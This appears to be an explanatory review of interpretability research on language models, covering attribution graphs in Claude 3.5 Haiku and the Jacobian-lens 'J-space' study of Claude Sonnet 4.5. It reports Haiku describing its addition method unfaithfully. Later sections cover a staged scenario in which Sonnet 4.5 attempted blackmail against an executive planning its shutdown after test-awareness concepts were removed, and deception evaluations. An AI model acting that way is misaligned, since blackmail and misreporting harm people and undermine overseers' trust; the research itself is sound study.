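Cammarata's essay drew sharp criticism. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models is understood, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, a co-author of Google DeepMind's December 2025 article, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. The later November experiments partly answer Potts's complaint that the essay was little more than a hunch, but his complaint about the underlying problems still stands.

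Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because describing a neuron is different from explaining what the network computes with it. A description gives the texts that activate a neuron and what it adds. An explanation of an answer also has to show how the active neurons combine, and in the largest Gemma 3 model some 286,000 of them contribute to a single token. In the simulation test, researchers used descriptions to replace one neuron while the rest of the model ran as usual. Replacing all the neurons with simulated ones at once would be a much harder test, since small errors in early layers could grow in later ones.

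Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model recall a fact incorrectly, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Each of these neurons makes an interpretable contribution, but the model's answer depends on the sum of the contributions. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The choice of texts also limits the claims. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody has anticipated. The post suggests trying the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and checking whether the descriptions predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

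Neurons also need to be judged on the practical tests that SAEs failed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much like SAE features. They worked about as well as trained steering vectors when used for steering, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models. Unlike SAEs, they need no extra training. Showing how neurons or features combine to produce a particular answer requires another method. The most developed one so far, the attribution graph, uses trained features instead of neurons.

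## Three answers traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

An attribution graph shows how the features active on a prompt led to one answer. Most of its nodes are features, and each arrow shows how strongly one node raised or lowered another, or the score of an output token. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the company. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used it to study answers about geography, poetry, arithmetic and other subjects.

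### How researchers build a graph

A sparse autoencoder doesn't show how the model gets from one internal state to the next. A transcoder does part of this job. It is a separate network that reads the same input as an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output, using only a few features at a time. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = the sum of W_dec,k→ℓ a_k over all layers k up to ℓ

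Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature strengths there, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of what that layer's MLP adds. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A feature found at layer 5 can help predict the output of layer 5 and every later layer, so a step the model repeats over many layers can appear as a single feature. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

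Substituting these features for the MLP layers gives a replacement model that is far from a perfect copy of the original. For Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7% on a normalised scale. A smaller 18-layer test model and its replacement predicted the same next token only about half the time, on a test that excluded very easy tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the estimate. They also copy the attention weights from the original model's run and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features describe the original's procedure.

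Fixing the attention weights also makes the arithmetic simple. An arrow's strength is the source feature's activation times a weight, and each feature's input is the sum of the strengths of the arrows that reach it. The following example uses invented numbers for a feature that makes the model say "Austin".

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
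| "say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" | 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Error term | | | 0.5 |

The total is 4.0. Named features account for 3.5 of it, and the other 0.5 comes from something the transcoder missed. If nothing else changed, removing "Texas" would halve the total.

A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Software removes the least influential parts. The smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group related features by hand, for example all those about Texas.

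Finally, Lindsey and colleagues test the graph by changing features in Haiku itself, usually by setting a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength. The technique holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically and can't contradict it. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

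### Earlier work on how models recall facts

Before attribution graphs, researchers studied factual recall by patching and blocking whole components. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", to obscure what the sentence was about, then used activation patching to restore one original state at a time.

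Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model take in a subject and add stored facts about it.

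They tested the idea by changing a fact. They treated one of an MLP layer's matrices, W, as a memory that turns a key k (the subject) into a value v (what the model recalls about it), so that Wk ≈ v. To store a new value v* for the key k*, they used

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C records how keys usually vary. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the result changes only by Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is small if k is unrelated to k*. Such an edit could make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test of 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2% before editing.

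In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out how the fact then reaches the answer in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". In their account, early MLP layers first add many related facts to the vector at the subject's last token. When they applied the logit lens to "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The last position of the prompt then receives information about the relation, which is ownership in the Beats Music prompt, and attention heads use it to extract the right fact from the subject's vector.

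Geva and colleagues found this order by blocking attention from the last position. Blocking its attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers cut the probability by 35 to 45%. They also found that attention heads extracted the fact in about 70% of the predictions.

Knowing where a model stores a fact turned out to be little help in choosing where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, repeated the restoration test on 652 facts that GPT-J knew and tried to edit each fact at several layers. The correlation between the restoration effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for editing, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and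 adding the restoration results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 worked well even for facts that the test located elsewhere.

This doesn't refute the account of recall, because the residual stream is a sum and a strong enough addition at one layer may override what another layer wrote. But it does mean a successful edit isn't good evidence that the model normally keeps the fact at the edited location. The location also varies between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLP layers play a key role in GPT-type models, while Qwen-type models rely more on attention.

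An attribution graph of a simple fact shows a similar combination of subject and relation. When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that favour naming any sport. Another runs from Michael Jordan's name to features about basketball. Ameisen and colleagues separately suppressed the features for the name and for "sport". Each change had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other path.

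### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains two routes to this answer. In the first, Haiku works out the state before the capital. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin". The second route is a memorised association between the two cities, which appears as direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin".

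Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group in Haiku. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model output the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model output answers that weren't capitals.

In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Such a specific answer is good evidence that the Texas features represent the identity of the state. When the injected features did not represent a US state, the researchers sometimes had to activate them more strongly to change the answer.

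The California features used in the swap came from a prompt whose answer was also Sacramento, so they may have carried part of that answer. The intervention was also strong, so it doesn't show how much the direct route from Dallas to Austin normally contributes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds the more general objection that the features in the swap belong to the transcoder. The swap does change the original model's output, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the transcoder's features may not match any part of the original.

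Researchers outside Anthropic can now repeat this kind of test. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of open models. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode describe several independent versions of the method in a joint report on the website Neuronpedia. The researchers reproduced many of the original findings, though small models offered less interesting behaviour to study. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that the circuits for multi-step questions in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 look similar to Claude's.

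Researchers have also found intermediate steps with other methods. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes several studies in which models computed intermediate results layer by layer. In the model examined in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the state in a question like the one about Dallas would be easy to read by layer 5. After that layer, the probability of the final answer began to rise at a later position in the prompt. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models generally compute the steps in that order. It also examines cases where a model knows each fact separately but still gets the combined question wrong, which a trace of a correct answer can't explain.

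### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Haiku writes one token at a time, so it could start the second line without a planned ending and choose a suitable rhyming word only when it got there. The researchers expected to find this.

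The graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the newline token between the two lines. At that token, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also influenced the words before the rhyme by activating features for comparisons, which favoured the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit".

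The researchers also intervened at different tokens, one at a time, each time suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and adding one for "green" that they had found in another poem. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

In a larger test, the researchers added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line makes sense but no longer rhymes, so the added feature overrode the rhyme. The test is good evidence that such a feature can direct a whole line, but weaker evidence that Haiku usually plans this way, since the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed the features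 or the model may not have planned.

Hanna and Ameisen distinguish two abilities that the rabbit example combines. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to the future word. Hanna and Ameisen looked for both abilities in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

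The first experiment tested a very short plan. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" rather than "a" if it is going to say "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Its graphs contained "accountant" features that were active before the article. Removing such features made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying the features by five made the models much better at choosing it in cases they had got wrong.

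Couplets gave weaker results. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened features for a different sound. The model then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so it did plan forward. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the steered line and the original, then had the steered model finish each. It was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both, which suggests it hadn't adapted the earlier words to the new ending.

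In these Qwen3 models, information about the rhyme sound usually stays at the end of the first line until near the end of the second, when features that detect the approaching line ending cause attention heads to retrieve it. This resembles the lookbacks that models use to track who has which drink. A few graphs also contained features for a specific upcoming word, often where the rhyme required a set phrase such as "in the night". When the researchers used these features to steer models writing ordinary prose, larger models were more likely to write a whole phrase that suited the word.

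The newline result is even harder to reproduce in small models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six publicly available transcoders. Adding a rhyme feature at the newline strongly affected only the next word. In the main test, the added word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them. A typical line for the word "around" was "Around the beach he soon found out". The rhyme at the end did not change to match.

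Jacopin found these features by searching for ones that produce rhyming words, whereas Anthropic found its features by tracing back from a finished line. Jacopin's search could therefore have missed features that represent a plan, so Jacopin also ran a test without any transcoder. The test used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and copied the whole state at the newline from one poem into the other at every layer. The fourth line took the donor poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the change, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

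Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed often enough for this last test, and the original rhyming word was still in the prompt, where the model could retrieve it later. A model that retrieves its rhyme near the end of the line, as the Qwen3 models do, would give the same result. Jacopin treats the findings as a limit on where the Haiku result applies, not as a refutation. The findings are consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's evidence that planning grows with scale, though differences in training and transcoder quality could also contribute. A later rhyme test on Claude Opus 4.6 used a method that translates internal states into sentences.

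### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" with "95". In the graph, the information about the two numbers splits into parallel paths. One path adds approximate values, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get a sum near 92. Another adds the last digits, combining a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together, these results determine the answer. If the first path narrows the sum to the range 88 to 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5.

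The features that combine the digits act like entries in an addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs such a step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly receives a sum of the form g(x) + h(y) + c, with one part from each number and a constant. Write this as f(x, y). Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a feature detects sums of 5 by adding a separate contribution from each number. It has to be positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made from the same four contributions, so they have the same positive total, and at least one of them must be positive. The feature will then also respond to a sum that isn't 5. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore needs an intermediate layer of features for particular combinations.

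Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing features in Haiku. Suppressing the feature for a last digit of 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 largely intact. The model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the feature for a last digit of 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92, from 6 + 6. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The separation between the paths is better supported, because suppressing the features for the numbers' rough sizes weakened the estimate without affecting the last-digit path.

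The model also uses the 6-and-9 feature in texts that don't look like sums. In a list of academic references, the feature was active before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of a *Polymer* volume is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature therefore seems to perform a general calculation rather than just recognise a familiar arithmetic problem.

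Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They made a graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same features and parallel paths as before. Haiku had described a correct way to add the numbers, but not the one in the graph, so its account wasn't faithful.

The mismatch may come from training. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe the school method, but it learned to add because gradient descent strengthened whatever internal steps led to correct answers, whether or not the model could describe them. This is an interpretation, since the graph traces the answer "95" and not the words of the explanation. The mismatch also doesn't show that Haiku was hiding anything, because a model can describe its method wrongly when it has no access to the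 method it used.

The model's account may still be partly right. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that probes could detect carries in three-digit addition with nearly perfect accuracy by layer 19 of the model it studied. But this information could be a by-product that that model didn't use to add. There must have been a carry if the sum's last digit is smaller than the last digit of either number, so a model could represent the carry without carrying the 1 as a separate step.

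The trace may not fully describe how Haiku adds. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and Tegmark in which language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry. According to the joint report on Neuronpedia, a transcoder can "shatter" such a shape into many separate features, because it is trained to preserve information but not geometry. The addition table in Haiku's graph might therefore be many pieces of one smooth calculation. Ameisen and colleagues see the two descriptions as largely compatible, with the helix's components corresponding to rough size and last digits. Neither description supports Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1.

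### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The three answers above come from that quarter, and even there the simplified diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model did. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) repeats a common criticism that circuits traced on carefully designed prompts often fail to generalise to messier text.

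The method can fail completely on unusual prompts. In one example, someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd capitals and misspellings, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

A standard graph also shows only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names switch off. To explain why Haiku made something up, researchers may need to know why these features were inactive, which the graph doesn't show.

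The replacement model can respond differently from the original to the same change, even where a graph looks complete. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew from layer to layer. The graphs did better at ranking which features would affect which others, with a correlation of 0.72 between predicted influence and the measured effect of removing a feature. This supports using the graphs to decide what to test, but long chains of arrows need more checking than short ones.

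Each graph also covers a single prompt. It can show how a model adds 36 and 59, but explaining how the model adds any two numbers requires comparing many graphs. This is difficult because the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

The most serious gap is that the method doesn't explain attention patterns. It takes the attention weights from the original run as given, so a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why a head attended to the earlier token. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence in which "Aunt Sally" appears once and then "Aunt" appears again. Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph has arrows from the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show the match between the two instances of "Aunt", which is the essential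 step in an induction head.

The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that Haiku answered "B" because it had copied information from option B, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. By testing features separately, the researchers found three that mark a correct answer, but they could only guess at how attention heads use them. Their intervention experiments also kept attention fixed, so they can't show where heads would have attended after a change. The patching experiments are still more informative for entity binding, lookbacks and other behaviour that depends on matching queries with keys. The Neuronpedia report mentions an extension of attribution graphs that includes attention, but nobody had reproduced it on open models when the report appeared.

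## The concepts a model is ready to put into words

A model can use information that it can't describe. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave the wrong account of how it had added 36 and 59. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked which internal states a model can put into words, and whether those states share other properties. The Anthropic researchers developed a method for finding such states, the Jacobian lens, and applied it mostly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that a small part of the model's activity supports both its reports and much of its silent reasoning. They compare this part to the global workspace, which one neuroscience theory describes as a shared channel that makes information consciously accessible in the brain.

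### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose we add a tiny vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The later layers carry the change forward, so it alters the final vector at the same position and at later ones. If the change is small enough, its effect at position t′ is nearly linear:

change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The matrix of derivatives in brackets is the Jacobian. Multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix gives the approximate effect on every token's score.

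A Jacobian from one prompt mixes what a state generally makes the model say with how the model is using that state at the moment. Suppose δ points in a direction that stands for spiders. In a question about legs, it may raise "eight" more than "spider". These invented numbers show its effect on both scores in three prompts:

| Prompt | Effect on "spider" | Effect on "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about legs | 0.2 | 0.9 |
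| A question about webs | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| A story set in a garden | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The effect on "eight" depends on the question, so it largely cancels out when averaged, while the effect on "spider" recurs. Averaging therefore identifies what the model could say because of this state, even if it is about to say something else.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, taken from text similar to pretraining data:

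J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the usual rescaling before the output. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each token also has a direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector, which is the token's row of W_U J_ℓ. Researchers can add, remove or swap these vectors to test what they do.

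The logit lens is the same formula without J_ℓ, so it doesn't correct for the format of earlier layers. In one example, the model answered a question with "red" after working out that it was about Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but produced meaningless fragments below layer 58 (layers are numbered from 0 to 100 by depth). The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, skipping the intermediate steps.

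The Jacobian lens also counts effects on later tokens. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considers this the main source of its measured advantage over the logit lens. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, Nanda notes that versions of the lens that count only effects on the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests.

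### The J-space

A vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can reproduce practically any activation. To pick out a meaningful part of it, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors at a time and forbid negative amounts:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0

Here the v's are J-lens vectors and k is usually no more than 25. The J-space is the set of all points of this form. If k were 1, it would consist of one ray per token, and if k were 2, it would also include the wedge between every pair of rays. For a given activation, an algorithm looks for the closest such combination, which is the activation's J-space component. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

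The researchers illustrate the method with the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." Sonnet 4.5 only counted to five. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the next token of the count replaced these words. The model was evidently tracking its progress and representing the topic of introspection, but the words don't establish that it was examining its own states.

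### Five properties and how the researchers tested them

The lens selects states by their effect on output, so these states must have some connection to what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also tested whether other representations of the same concepts would work as well.

Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer, and when they replaced its vector with the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby". They then built representations of concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept. Only 6 to 7% of the variance in a typical representation lay in the J-space. Swapping just that part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the representation, although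 they had scaled both changes to the same size. Swapping the rest had no effect when they also prevented it from influencing the relevant J-space contents in later layers.

**Deliberate control.** The model had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". The model copied the sentence as usual. An instruction to think about citrus fruits similarly made "orange" appear in the lens.

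This control is limited. In the tests with categories and arithmetic, merely mentioning a concept put it in the J-space in most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it raised that share only slightly. Telling the model not to think about a concept barely suppressed it. The best evidence for control is that telling the model a concept was irrelevant to the task made it appear much less often.

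**Internal reasoning.** To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify the spider without naming it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, similar swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" vector simply contained part of the answer "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth. This experiment complements the Texas-to-California swap in Haiku because it uses directions from the model's own derivatives instead of features from a separately trained transcoder.

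A couplet gave some evidence of backward planning, which Hanna and Ameisen had looked for in Qwen3 models. At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model ended the line with "coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. This single example doesn't show how often the model plans this way.

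**Flexible reuse.** Gurnee and colleagues gave the model several questions about France and made the same swap, from "France" to "China", in each. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. One swap changed all the answers, so the questions did not each rely on a separate copy of the country. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers at normal strength. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents general readers with the country example, which comes from the category where the method worked best.

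**Selectivity.** The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This pattern held across eight passages, although the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in every task.

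Sometimes the information appeared in the J-space only when the model had to state it. Models track how many characters are in a line so they can break lines at the right width. While Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with regular line breaks, no numbers appeared in the lens. When it had to state the length of a line, numbers did appear, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement had no effect on where it broke lines.

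### Noticing an inserted concept

Jack Lindsey, who supervised the J-space project, published earlier evidence on self-report in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He told Claude models that researchers might insert a thought into their activations, added a vector for some concept, and asked whether they noticed anything. When he added a vector for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 described something related to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and vector strength, the model detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It very rarely reported a thought when Lindsey had inserted nothing.

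Gurnee and colleagues adapted the test for J-lens vectors. They inserted a vector, such as the one for "lightning", while Sonnet 4.5 was reading the user's message. They wrote the start of its reply, in which it claimed to have detected a thought, and let the model continue by naming the thought. It named the inserted concept in most trials, and the word didn't appear earlier in the reply.

Sonnet 4.5 only had to name a concept, while Opus 4.1 also had to notice that one had been inserted, so the higher success rate doesn't mean that introspection had improved. Sonnet 4.5 would name something even with nothing inserted, and its most likely answer was then "elephant", a word the lens had already shown while the model was reading the message. It seems to have taken the word from its J-space. The test is therefore good evidence about where such reports come from, but weaker evidence that the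 model can tell when someone has interfered with its activations.

### What survives without the J-space

To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to say next, since removing those would have directly disrupted its output. The model still wrote fluently, and its scores hardly changed on classifying sentiment, judging grammar, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero when they removed the directions over the widest range of layers.

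Some forms of simple recall also survived, but the results don't divide neatly between recall and reasoning. The model did much worse on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with no answer options. Its scores there, and on summarising, translating and writing sonnets, fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with nothing removed. Choosing an answer from a list may therefore need less of the J-space than producing one.

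On school maths problems, the ablation did much less damage when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise hold in the J-space.

### Which layers take part

In Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Useful content appears at around layer 38 and lasts until about layer 92. In this range, the top-ranked words tend to persist from one token to the next. In the last layers, they mostly match the model's next token.

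The lens itself could have produced this pattern, since its approximation may work badly in early layers. The researchers therefore ran a test that didn't depend on it. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended them with an artificial mixture of two countries' embeddings:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

As α rose from 0 to 1, activations in the early layers moved gradually from country B to country A. From about layer 38 onward, activations stayed close to country B and then switched abruptly to country A. This suggests that something in the model changes at that depth, but the test doesn't rule out content in earlier layers that the model could report but the lens can't read.

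The J-space also does different things at different depths. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a sentence that implied France without naming it, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it from layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. The earlier representation apparently helps the model hold back an answer.

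Other components make unusually strong use of J-space content. In the middle layers, MLP layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. A small group of attention heads copies J-space content between tokens. Switching off these heads cut the rate at which the model named an inserted concept from 54% to 9%, but changed its top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. Switching off random heads did not reduce the naming rate.

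### What post-training changes

The J-space exists after pretraining, but post-training changes what appears in it. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. While reading this sentence, the post-trained model had "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in its J-space. The base model had "pain", "now" and "feels", the same words it had when the dose was a safe 1,000 mg. In similar tests, base models usually represented the assistant's reaction only once the reply had begun. An assistant can prepare its response while reading the user's message because, unlike a base model, it doesn't have to predict what the user will write next.

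Post-training also adds signs that the model monitors its own behaviour. When the researchers told the model not to think about something, the concept usually appeared anyway. In the post-trained model, "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, compared with 30% and 17% in the base model. None of these words appeared when the researchers told the model to think about the concept. They call their interpretation tentative, because the model might be responding to the instruction itself rather than to its failure to follow it.

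Some of these unspoken judgements affect behaviour. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space early on, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the vectors for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused in most cases, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test only partly explains its good behaviour.

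### Training a model on what it would say if asked

If a model reasons with concepts it could put into words, changing what it would say about a situation might also change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training:

1. They took 10,000 tasks, let Haiku 4.5 work on each, and stopped it at a random point.
2. They added a question asking the model to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do.
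3. The model wrote a reflection with some of Anthropic's written principles in front of it.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection, with the loss covering only the reflection's tokens.

The model was never trained on better behaviour in the tasks themselves, and it wasn't asked to reflect during the evaluation. In one test, it had to summarise the progress of an agent that had made up a software bug. The model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In a second test, a hidden instruction told the model to deceive the user, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

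After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space before the model answered. Removing 176 vectors for such words returned the trained model's dishonesty score to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25, which is strong evidence that these concepts produced most of the improvement. The deception test was less clear because removing 63 vectors raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 but also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. Some of the increase may therefore have come from a general loss of ethical concepts.

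### Gaps in the lens, and a replication

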